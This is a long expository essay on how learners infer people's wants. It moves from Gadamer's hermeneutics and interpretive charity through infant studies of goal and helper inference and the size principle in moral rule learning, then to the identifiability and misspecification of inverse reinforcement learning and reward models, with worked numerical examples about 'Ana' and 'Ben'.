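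Gadamer thought the Enlightenment had given prejudgement its bad name. In German legal usage, a *Vorurteil* (prejudgement) had been a provisional ruling before the final verdict. Enlightenment writers used the word for a judgement without a proper foundation, and they especially distrusted judgements taken from tradition or authority. Gadamer called this distrust a prejudice against prejudice. Accepting an authority can be reasonable, for instance when a patient recognises that her doctor knows more than she does.

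The charge is effective against anyone who hopes to start with no prejudgements at all. It has less force against a more modest Enlightenment thinker, who admits to having many and wants to be able to question any one of them. Gadamer's argument, like Mitchell's argument about bias, establishes that a reader needs some prejudgements without showing that she needs the ones she has. (Gadamer did propose a way to sort good ones from bad, which Jürgen Habermas thought too trusting of tradition.)

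The reversed accounts show that going round the circle corrects a prejudgement only when some of the evidence can count against it. A reader who takes a bitter letter for a kind one will probably find sentences that don't fit. But an interpreter who has reversed all of a woman's beliefs and meanings will never find one, however long he listens.

### Principles and data sets

Razeghi applies Gadamer's ideas to AI alignment. Developers often give a model general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, but Razeghi argues that these do not settle a particular case until somebody interprets them. For example, a careful parent and a person planning suicide might both ask which common medicines are dangerous together, and a rater has to decide which principle matters more before choosing between a full answer and a cautious one.

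Razeghi's evidence comes from a study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). They sorted comparisons between pairs of answers by whether the relevant principles from a list all favoured the same answer, conflicted, or didn't decide the matter. Razeghi reports, without giving a figure, that the last two categories made up a large portion of the data. How raters ranked the principles in practice also differed between data sets.

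This is good evidence that a written list leaves much to the raters' judgement. Raters also sometimes disagreed even where the principles all pointed the same way, which is harder to fit into the argument. Razeghi treats these cases as misreadings of the principles, but carelessness would also produce them, and a final label of "better" or "worse" does not show which was the cause. Razeghi recommends that raters and systems record why they let one principle override another, as judges do.

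Razeghi also concludes that testers have to look at what the model itself produces. A model can deal with an unclear principle by asking the user a question first, and a data set of fixed answers cannot show how often it would do that.

Another use of Gadamer concerns algorithms in general. Daniel Stader's *Algorithms Don't Have a Future* is about the relation between judgement and calculation, and introduces the idea of a "reflected prejudiced use" of algorithms. In a commentary titled *Algorithms Don't Have A Past*, Lindia (2024) argues that algorithms harden structural prejudices from the programmer and exemplary prejudices from the data set. In a reward model, the decision to record one winner per pair without a reason would plausibly be a structural prejudice, and the raters' liking for confident answers would be an exemplary one. Lindia suggests that full transparency may therefore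 be impossible, but sees this as an opportunity to develop Stader's idea of reflective use.

A reward model's prejudgements can fairly be said to "harden" once its developers stop training it. Gadamer's reader can revise her expectations as she reads, but a finished reward model will keep scoring confident answers highly whatever anyone says about them. Developers can still retrain the model, though, and someone who knows about the prejudgement can correct for it.

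### Does charity make everyone look like the interpreter?

If an interpreter has to find other people mostly right by his own standards, he may fail to notice when they differ from him. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* gives the example of three people who interpret the same woman charitably. Their own beliefs and desires differ, so they will reach three different conclusions about hers. This matters in practice for a reward model, because its raters are often guessing what somebody else wanted.

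*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a different objection to Lewis's principles. If an interpreter adjusts them to fit whatever Karl does, then any behaviour will confirm them, and they add nothing to his understanding of Karl. This is partly right. Karl's behaviour alone could not refute charity, just as a complete policy could not refute a planner. But charity still favours some interpretations over others, and a helper that uses it will treat Karl differently from one that doesn't.

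A common reply to the worry about difference is to replace charity with a "principle of humanity", a term Richard Grandy introduced in 1973. The aim is to make people intelligible rather than right. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man Paul can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. Out of sight in the garden, a philosopher is drinking a martini. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul's belief true would say it was about the man in the garden. It is much more sensible to conclude that Paul is wrong about the man in front of him, because anyone in his place would make the same mistake.

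Lewis's improved charity already works like this, since it credits Karl with the errors that the interpreter would have made in his place. Imperfect Cognitions' *The Nature of Representation* (2015), an interview with Williams, contrasts it with Davidson's aim of finding people right about what is true and good. For Lewis, an interpretation is not improved by giving someone a more accurate belief if they had no grounds for it. Williams also defends the emphasis on rationality because we interpret people partly to reason with them, and there is little point in offering reasons to someone who can't respond to them. Elliott adds that Lewis never required people to be ideally rational. Common sense credits them only with enough rationality to be understood, and it expects lapses.

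An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity still relies on his own standards, because he has to decide what is intelligible, and people are often wrong about that. In many parts of the world some people, especially pregnant women, crave clay and eat it, though philosophers use wanting a saucer of mud as a stock example of a desire nobody could understand. These people may have further reasons for eating clay, so theirs may not be the bare desire Lewis had in mind, but an interpreter who ruled out the craving in advance would misread them. Lewis called his presumptions defeasible, meaning that enough evidence could overturn them.

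### From texts to wants

A value learner also needs prior judgements, since the bubble and the reversed planner are problems about wants. But the judgements Davidson relies on apply less well to wants than to beliefs. His interpreter can check a speaker's belief about snow by looking at the snow, which they can both see. When Karl orders raw eel, nothing about the eel makes wanting it correct. Two people can understand each other perfectly and have opposite tastes in food, so a value learner has less reason to expect agreement about desires than about the weather. It only needs to assume that a person's wants make sense given the life that person leads.

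Gadamer's reader also interprets a text that somebody wrote in order to be understood, whereas most choices aren't meant to communicate anything. Ana doesn't take the cake to inform anyone about her preferences, and a learner that interprets her behaviour as if she did will infer meanings that aren't there.

A value learner has an advantage over a reader, because Ana can object when it gets her wrong. Her objection is new evidence, and it may concern the assumption that misled the learner, such as the assumption that people want what they habitually take. The learner still has to judge whether she is right about herself.

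## What do children assume when they learn what others want and what is allowed?

Children learn what their parents want and what the household forbids, so they must have some of the assumptions that a value learner needs. Psychologists have tried to find out what these assumptions are and how early they appear. Babies can't report their expectations, so most experiments measure how long they look at a scene. An experimenter repeats the scene until the baby loses interest, then changes something. Babies tend to look longer at what they did not expect.

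### A ball that jumps over nothing

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed babies an animation in which a ball jumps over an obstacle to reach another ball. They then removed the obstacle and showed the ball either making the same jump or going straight across. The babies looked longer at the jump, suggesting that they expected the straight path. If they had learned only the movement, the straight path should have surprised them more. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports the same result at nine months. Other babies saw the obstacle behind the ball from the start, so the jump had never served a purpose, and they did not form this expectation.

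Csibra concludes that babies expect something with a goal to take an efficient route to it, and calls this tendency a bias. The bias also lets them work out goals they have never seen anyone reach. In another animation, twelve-month-olds saw a big ball follow a small one but never catch it. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap, while the big ball went round. When the experimenters widened the gap, the babies looked longer if the big ball still took the detour, as if they had understood that it was chasing the small one. The expectation of efficiency is close to the principle Lewis called rationalization, but Csibra thinks that babies can apply it without crediting the ball with beliefs or desires.

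Imitation provides evidence that doesn't depend on looking times. Fourteen-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most of them copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been using them to hold a blanket round her shoulders. When her hands were busy, the babies apparently saw no reason to touch the light with their own foreheads.

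*Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) found this expectation in younger babies. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked longer at an agent when it took the harder of two ways to the same goal (about 10 seconds) than when it took the easier one (about 8 seconds).

None of this shows that the assumption is innate. Csibra argues that it doesn't depend on long experience of people, since babies apply it to balls on a screen, but six-month-old babies have already spent months watching people.

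### What effort reveals

A baby who expects people to act efficiently can work out what someone wants, but not how much they want it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether babies judge this by the effort someone will make, in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017). In their first experiment, a circle jumped a low barrier to reach a square but refused to jump a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach a triangle but refused to jump a high one. If the three jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the square must be worth between 1 and 2 units to the circle, and the triangle between 2 and 3.

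The circle reached the square and the triangle equally often, so counting visits would not show which one it preferred. Then both shapes stood on level ground, equally far away. The babies looked for an average of 28 seconds when the circle went to the square and 22 seconds when it went to the triangle, so they seem to have expected it to prefer the triangle.

Babies might have used height, distance or speed instead of effort, so Liu and colleagues replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, and then with gaps of different widths. They got the same result. Across all three experiments, 80 ten-month-olds looked for about 27 seconds at the less expected choice and 22 seconds at the other. The babies could not yet jump or climb like this themselves.

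Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose a model that covers these findings and many others. In this model, people assume that others choose the plan with the highest utility, which is the reward of the outcome minus the cost of the actions:

$$U = R - C$$

People also expect some mistakes. The model makes the probability of a plan proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{U}{\kappa}\right)$$

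where κ is a positive number that is larger for people who choose more erratically. An observer who knows the costs can use this formula to predict what someone will do, or use Bayes' rule to infer the rewards from what they did.

Suppose κ is 1 and a child wonders whether a toy is worth 1 or 3 to its sister. She can fetch the toy or stay where she is, and staying has a utility of zero. If fetching takes no effort, she will do it 73% of the time if the toy is worth 1 and 95% if it is worth 3, so seeing her fetch it multiplies the odds in favour of 3 by only 1.3. If the effort of fetching lowers her utility by 2, the probabilities are 27% and 73%, and seeing her fetch it multiplies the odds by 2.7. Refusing an easy task, however, is better evidence of not caring than refusing a hard one.

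Children reason in roughly this way. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed five-year-olds a puppet that chose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, but chose the cookies when those were closer. The children concluded that it preferred crackers, although it had chosen each once. Two-year-olds watched one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another start it only after several tries. When both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, the children judged the less competent one nicer.

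The naive utility calculus is a model of how people think others choose, which may not match how others actually choose. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that this simplification can lead us to misjudge people. For example, if a friend fails to do an easy favour, we may decide that she doesn't care, when she wanted to help but planned badly.

Different combinations of costs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. A woman who runs five miles and ends up back at her own front door presumably likes running, since she gained nothing from where she ended up. But if she runs five miles to a bakery, she may like running, bread or both. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think people settle such cases by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, unless that fails to explain the behaviour.

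The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by fixing most of the planner in advance. It requires κ to be positive, which makes better plans more likely than worse ones and so eliminates the sign flip. A mother who wants her children to suffer and reliably fails would need a negative κ. If the model is right, children rule out that possibility without having to gather evidence against it.

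### Helpers and hinderers

Working out what people want is different from judging whether they behave well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies judge others before they can talk. The babies watched a character struggle to climb a hill while another pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Most then reached for the helper, which many people took as a sign of an early moral sense.

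Later attempts to repeat this experiment have mostly failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, but 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, exactly as expected by chance. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) then coordinated the same experiment in 37 laboratories for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, and about 49% of infants chose the helper.

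The consortium behind that study, which includes Hamlin, cannot easily tell whether the problem lay in the phenomenon, the method or something else, such as the pandemic (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, 2026). *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) did find a preference, using a different scene and measuring where babies looked instead of what they reached for. Babies may favour helpers in some settings, but this preference is much weaker evidence of what children bring to moral learning than it seemed in 2007.

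When babies see one character help another, they seem to conclude that the helper cares about that character, not that it is generally kind. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, ran four experiments with 14- and 15-month-olds, 52 in each. The babies first saw one character help a climber and another hinder it. When the climber later needed a wall moved, the babies looked longer if the hinderer moved it (21 seconds) than if the helper did (17 seconds). When a stranger needed the help, they looked equally long whichever character helped.

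When the climber and a stranger both needed help, the babies showed no expectation about which one the helper would choose. Pepe and colleagues suggest that the babies could not rule out that the helper cared even more about the stranger. In the last experiment, the helper chose one character over a second and the second over a third. The researchers conclude that babies can use such choices to infer how strongly the helper cares about each character.

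### Is there an innate moral grammar?

In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Noam Chomsky claimed that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from experience alone, so they must be born with part of it. *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy* names Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail as recent defenders of a similar view of morality. They note that many people draw fine moral distinctions, judging it worse to cause harm than to allow it, and worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Even young children appear to draw some of these distinctions, although adults hardly ever explain them. Supporters of this view, called nativists, conclude that children are born with something like a moral grammar.

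Both sides can cite Dahl's recordings, because mothers corrected their toddlers often, but seldom for hurting someone and mostly without giving a reason.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, reply that children could learn such distinctions from limited evidence by ordinary statistical reasoning. Their argument uses the size principle, which says that when several hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that allows fewer possibilities gains more support from each example. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a game. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if the die had ten sides. By Bayes' rule, the rolls favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹²,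 or about 460 to 1.

Now suppose a child is learning a rule about toys. There are four ways to break one, such as stamping on it, and twelve ways to let one get broken, such as leaving it on the stairs. A narrow rule forbids only the first four actions, while a wide rule forbids all 16. The child sees three violations, and each time someone has broken a toy. If each example is a random draw from what the rule forbids, its probability is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/16 under the wide one. The likelihood ratio for all three is

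$$\left(\frac{1/4}{1/16}\right)^3 = 4^3 = 64$$

If the child started at 10 to 1 against the narrow rule, the odds are now 64/10, or 6.4 to 1 in its favour. The rule's probability has gone from 9% to 86%, even though nobody has told the child that letting a toy get broken is allowed.

### What the size principle takes for granted

The calculation compared only two rules. Suppose the three examples were stamping, throwing and bending. A rule against exactly those three actions also fits, and because it is smaller still, the examples are (4/3)³, or about 2.4, times as likely under it as under the narrow rule. A child who gave every possible set of forbidden actions the same prior would tend to think that anything they had not seen forbidden was allowed. To learn a rule against breaking toys, the child needs a list of candidate rules, or a prior, that favours "breaking toys" over "stamping, throwing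 and bending", so Mitchell's point applies here too. A nativist could accept the statistics and still argue that ideas such as causing, allowing and intending are innate.

The calculation also assumed that each forbidden action was equally likely to appear as an example. But parents may notice a stamped-on toy more readily than one left on the stairs. If they react only to breaking, the examples will come from the same four actions under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds remain 10 to 1 against the narrow rule.

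Young children are sensitive to how someone chose the examples they see. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a study in which 15-month-olds watched someone take three blue toys from a box and show that they squeaked. When most of the toys in the box were blue, the infants expected the yellow ones to squeak too. When blue toys were rare, the infants didn't expect this, presumably because the person seemed to have picked the blue ones on purpose. The study doesn't show that children make the right assumption when their parents scold them. Peterson et al. (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, describe the size principle as an additional assumption about how people generalise, and consider it unsettled whether the principle is a general law.

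A prior for narrow rules might itself be learned. Nichols and colleagues found that people need only a single example to infer a rule against causing an outcome. In the toy case, one example favours the narrow rule by only 4 to 1, which would not overcome prior odds of 10 to 1 against it, so people probably don't start with such odds. Ayars and Nichols propose that most of the rules people learn are about what one does, so people come to expect the same of the next rule. They call this expectation an overhypothesis, a term from Goodman. But the child needed some bias to learn the earlier rules, and the proposal doesn't explain where that bias came from.

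Children also need an assumption about actions that no rule mentions. Mikhail thinks the principle "whatever is not forbidden is allowed" belongs to the innate grammar. Nichols thinks children could learn it from how people teach. If a parent lists the things a child must not touch, the child can reasonably infer that the parent would have mentioned any other forbidden things.

Nativists can reply that children learn much more than these distinctions, including when self-defence or an honest mistake excuses harm, and when there is a duty to rescue. May raises a related worry that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are failures to act. Nichols's account allows children to learn wide rules if they get evidence of them, but someone would have to show that they get enough. *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* (2019) suggests another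 explanation, that children make up for thin moral evidence with their models of what other people believe, want and intend.

The size principle can lead a careful learner to an unfair rule. Suppose a child hears adults condemn theft only when the victim belongs to their own village. Each example makes the narrower rule, "don't steal from villagers", more probable relative to "don't steal". Partington, Nichols and Kushnir present experiments and models in which learners acquire such parochial rules by rational statistical inference, without any deep-rooted tribal bias. The fault may lie in the evidence. May points out that it consists mainly of what parents or society count as a violation.

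People can also widen a rule without anyone correcting their sample. May's example is Americans' attitudes to gay people, which changed within a few decades across many age groups and religious denominations. May thinks an important cause was that people already loved a child or friend who then came out, and noticed they could not consistently accept that person's relationship while rejecting others like it.

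### Do people everywhere explain behaviour alike?

Armstrong and Mindermann think people agree about what others want because they share normative assumptions, though they also mention that Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently. The classic evidence for this difference comes from the psychologist Joan Miller (1984), who asked people in the United States and Hindus in India to explain other people's behaviour. According to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, Miller took the explanations that referred to either the person or the situation and calculated what share referred to the person's character or attitudes. The share was higher among Americans, and the gap was larger between adults than between children, which suggests that people learn much of the difference as they grow up.

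Other comparisons found a similar pattern. In *Culture and cause*, American and Chinese students differed over the causes of social events but not of physical ones. English-language newspapers also put more weight on the criminal's character than Chinese-language papers did when explaining the same crimes. Morris, Menon and Ames argue in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* that cultures also differ over what can act. Americans mostly attribute agency to individuals, while people elsewhere may attribute it mainly to groups, or to gods or fate.

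Researchers are unsure how far these differences go. Bender and Beller reviewed research on culture and causal thinking and found that few researchers had studied culture's role and that it was poorly understood. The evidence for a shared starting point is also limited, because psychologists have tested babies from only a small part of the world. As a warning, McMillan and colleagues cite another of their studies, in which babies heard recordings of North American adults talking to infants. Babies growing up with North American English preferred this kind of speech more strongly than babies learning other languages did.

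Miller's results concern how people explain behaviour, not what they judge reasonable or worth wanting, so they don't directly show that Americans and Indians have different normative assumptions. But explanations affect what a learner infers about someone's wants. Suppose Ana takes cake at a colleague's birthday party. An observer who looks to her character will conclude that she likes cake. One who looks to the situation may conclude that refusing would have been rude, and will learn almost nothing about whether she likes it. Both assume that she is acting sensibly in pursuit of something she wants. People everywhere may well share that assumption, but a helper would need more than that to work out what food Ana likes.

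## What do working preference learners assume, and what do wrong assumptions cost?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make, so engineers who build preference learners state in advance how they assume wants produce choices, then infer people's wants from their choices. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The approach can work at scale. Google trained a learner on 110 million trips to find out how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

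### Two formulas for choice

Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a formula in physics, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, including whatever it leads to later, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues used the same formula to describe how children think about other people, with κ in place of 1/β.

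The Bradley-Terry model covers comparisons between two things, and developers commonly use it to train reward models:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1, so an option that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen.

The randomness in these formulas may come from mistakes, but there are other explanations. Economists usually assume that people choose perfectly, but that passing influences unseen by the observer change what is best for them. Many machine-learning researchers assume that people put some value on varying their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' version and the machine-learning version predict exactly the same behaviour, so watching people choose cannot show which is right. But a helper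 might need to know why someone's choices vary. If Ana takes fruit one day in five by mistake, the helper should bring her cake every day, but if she really wants fruit on those days, it should ask her each morning.

Both formulas assume that people make fewer errors when more is at stake, and that the errors don't favour any particular kind of option. Christiano and colleagues also allow for a 10% chance of a random answer. This adds errors that don't depend on the stakes, but they don't favour any kind of option either.

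The formulas also treat choices as independent of one another. If a team of raters all like confident answers, the learner counts their thousand votes as a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Economists similarly assume that the hidden influences on one choice are unrelated to those on the next. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this assumption as restrictive and says economists make it to keep the computation manageable. Assuming that options are independent also leads to errors. Suppose Ana takes cake 80% of the time and fruit 20%, and the canteen puts out a second, identical cake. The Boltzmann formula now predicts 44% for each cake and 11% for fruit, though a second cake gives her no reason to eat less fruit.

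Finally, the learner puts everyone on a single scale. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben takes cake two thirds of the time. With β = 1 for both of them, the learner infers that cake beats fruit by 1.39 points for Ana and 0.69 for Ben, and concludes that Ana wants it twice as much. But Ben may want it just as much and be less attentive. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers cannot separate the size of the rewards from the amount of randomness using choices alone, so they fix one of them. A reward model also pools its raters. If 60% of them always prefer one answer and 40% the other, it learns a gap of 0.41 points, a mild preference that none of them has.

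### Ana's impulse

Suppose Ana wants fruit, but on 80% of days she takes the cake on impulse. A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 calculates

$$r(\text{cake}) - r(\text{fruit}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

and credits her with a clear preference for cake. More data only makes it surer. After 100 lunches its 95% margin of error is about 0.49 points, and after 10,000 it is about 0.05.

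Under Bayes' rule, the evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose one hypothesis is that cake is better by 1.39 points and the other is that fruit is better by the same amount. Each cake Ana takes multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by 4, and each fruit divides them by 4. In 20 typical days she takes 16 cakes and 4 fruits, which multiplies the odds by 4¹², or nearly 17 million. A learner that began at a million to one in favour of fruit would now favour cake by about 17 to 1.

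The learner's predictions don't reveal its mistake, because it correctly predicts cake on 80% of days. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a trivial method that always fits, which is to set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For Ana this gives −0.22 for cake and −1.61 for fruit, a difference of 1.39. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that some reward function fits anyone who takes every available action at least occasionally. A good fit in a single environment is therefore no evidence that the person chooses the way the formula describes.

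A more realistic model would add a term *b* for the pull of the impulse:

$$r(\text{cake}) - r(\text{fruit}) + b = 1.39$$

The lunches determine only the sum of *b* and cake's advantage over fruit. Fruit is better by one point if *b* is 2.39, and cake is better by 1.39 if *b* is zero.

### Which ambiguities matter?

Some of what a learner cannot find out makes no difference to how it should act. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an ambiguity merely representational if it could not affect the best behaviour in any task. One example is whether the same constant has been added to every reward. Multiplying all of one person's rewards by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of that person's plans unchanged, but the scale matters when a helper has to divide its time between Ana and Ben.

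A more serious ambiguity arises when choices have later effects. Suppose Ben has one chance to take a one-day first-aid course, and each day counts 90% as much to him as the day before. If being qualified is worth 1 point a day from the next day on, its total value to him is 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9 points.

| What Ben wants | Reward for the day of the course | Reward for each later day if he is qualified | Total value of going |
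|---|---|---|---|
| He enjoys courses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| He dislikes courses but wants to be qualified | −8 | 1 | −8 + 9 = 1 |

If staying at home is worth nothing, he goes 73% of the time on either account. The general version of this ambiguity, potential shaping, takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation and changes the rewards to

$$r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

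where γ is the discount factor (0.9 for Ben), *s* is the present situation and *s′* is the next one. Each situation brings a credit, and each action repays in advance the discounted credit of the situation it leads to, so the choices stay the same. In the table, Φ is 10 when Ben is qualified and 0 otherwise.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this is the only ambiguity when someone follows the Boltzmann formula in one known environment. They also explain its size by counting. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free.

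A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Once the organisers stop giving out certificates, Ben will still go if he enjoys courses, but not if he only wanted to be qualified. Watching him choose a second course with the same certificate would not help. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, determine the rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which two environments are enough.

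Varied environments also make the model testable. In the example with 30 rewards, a second environment brings the number of observations to 40, so the formula may no longer fit. But it would still fit Ana's choices. If her impulse to take cake is equally strong everywhere, it affects her choices exactly as an extra reward for cake would, and this ambiguity remains however many environments the learner sees.

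Letting the learner choose the tasks does not separate Ana's taste from her impulse either, though it makes learning very fast. In Amin and colleagues' method, the learner attaches a bonus or penalty to an outcome and sees whether the person still chooses it. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers narrow a range of −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002. When the learner cannot choose the tasks, the person corrects it only after a serious mistake, and the number of corrections it needs has a fixed limit. Both results assume that the person chooses perfectly. A learner that offered Ana larger and larger bonuses for taking fruit would measure precisely how large a bonus overcomes her taste and her impulse together.

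### Anchors

A learner that sees only one environment can get the missing numbers from an anchor, an action whose reward it already knows in each situation. In a classic economic model of when to replace bus engines, replacing the engine is the anchor, because the cost of a new one is known.

Kang goes through the proof that an anchor is enough. The learner first infers the differences in value between actions from how often the person takes each one. It then uses the known rewards to work out what each situation is worth, and subtracts the value of what comes later from the value of each action, which leaves the immediate reward. Suppose the learner is given that staying at home is worth nothing to Ben and that being qualified is worth 1 point a day. He goes 73% of the time, so going is worth 1 point in total. The qualification contributes 9 points to that total, so the day itself must be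 worth −8.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that the learner needs to know only the average reward of some reference policy in each situation, not the reward of any single action. If it knows that this average is always zero, for example, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour. If letting a coin decide between cake and fruit would on average be worth nothing to Ana, then cake is worth 0.69 to her and fruit −0.69. The theorem still assumes the Boltzmann formula and a known discount factor, so it determines the numbers without correcting for her impulse.

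Sources disagree about how much an anchor assumes. Kang calls it a normalisation, not a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the assumption "far from innocuous". Ben's case shows why both descriptions are reasonable. If the learner wrongly assumes that being qualified is worth nothing to him, it still predicts his present choices perfectly. But it concludes that he enjoys courses, and will wrongly expect him to attend one that offers no certificate.

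The learner doesn't need an anchor for decisions within the same environment. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that behaviour that follows the formula determines the difference in value between any two plans, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Under both accounts of Ben, going is 1 point better than staying at home, so a helper can sign him up without knowing why he goes.

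According to *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the anchor economists use is often doing nothing, keeping things as they are, or leaving the market. This is plausible for someone reading a serial story online, who pays nothing and gets nothing after giving up on it, but less plausible for a person's life in general. One man may find an evening at home a relief while another finds it lonely, and a learner that sets its value to zero for both men will misjudge everything else they do.

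### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how wrong the learner's answer can be when people don't follow the formula it assumes. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 only if both functions rank all plans in the same order, and 1 if one reverses the other's ranking.

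They prove that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann formula is safe only if people behave exactly as the formula would predict for a slightly different reward function. Ana behaves as the formula would predict for someone whose tastes are the reverse of hers, so the learner's error about her is 1, the largest possible.

Some wrong settings do more harm than others. An error in β only rescales the rewards, so it doesn't change the ranking of plans. But Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, can leave a distance of 0.5 between the true and inferred reward functions, which they consider very large.

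Ben's course gives a mild example. Suppose the learner knows that being qualified is worth 1 point a day to him, but thinks he counts each day 91% as much as the day before, when the真 figure is 90%. It values the qualification at 10.1 points instead of 9, and concludes that he dislikes the course by 9.1 points instead of 8. The organisers then replace the certificate with a single prize the next day, worth 9.5 points. Ben will probably go, because 0.9 × 9.5 − 8 = 0.55. The learner calculates 0.91 × 9.5 − 9.1 ≈ −0.5 and expects him to stay at home. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future cover a wide range, so an error of one percentage point would be unusually small.

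They also prove that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to very different reward functions. This applies to any behavioural model, including the Boltzmann formula, in which a small change in rewards produces only a small change in behaviour. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the distance measure ignores the size of the rewards. If someone chooses cake over fruit 50.1% of the time, a tiny error in the count could lead the learner to infer that they prefer fruit. The measure treats this as a complete reversal, but a person who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing if a helper brings the wrong dessert.

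All these theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that some of the problems may disappear if the learner can rule out certain reward functions in advance, provided that it doesn't rule out the true one. Their longer paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of people led to large errors and more accurate models to smaller ones. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even though no theorem guarantees that a nearly correct one is good enough.

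### Learning the mistakes from data

Some researchers have tried to learn how people go wrong instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random errors can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

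Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people who were, for example, overconfident or short-sighted. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This wasn't enough to rule out the sign flip, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the loss from the network's inexact planning far outweighed the gain. Better networks might remove that problem, but somebody would still have to supply the known rewards or vouch for the person's competence.

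*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with mistakes that fade, such as those of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, a predictor can assume that their latest choice is the best one. When the person faces the same choice repeatedly, the theorem guarantees that the predictor's total loss exceeds the limit on the person's total loss by at most the loss from one bad choice. The stronger result, for people who follow the Boltzmann formula, also requires their estimates of the rewards to become more accurate, and the predictor has to know β and the sum of all the rewards, which fixes the rewards' overall level. Neither result covers Ana, because her impulse never fades.

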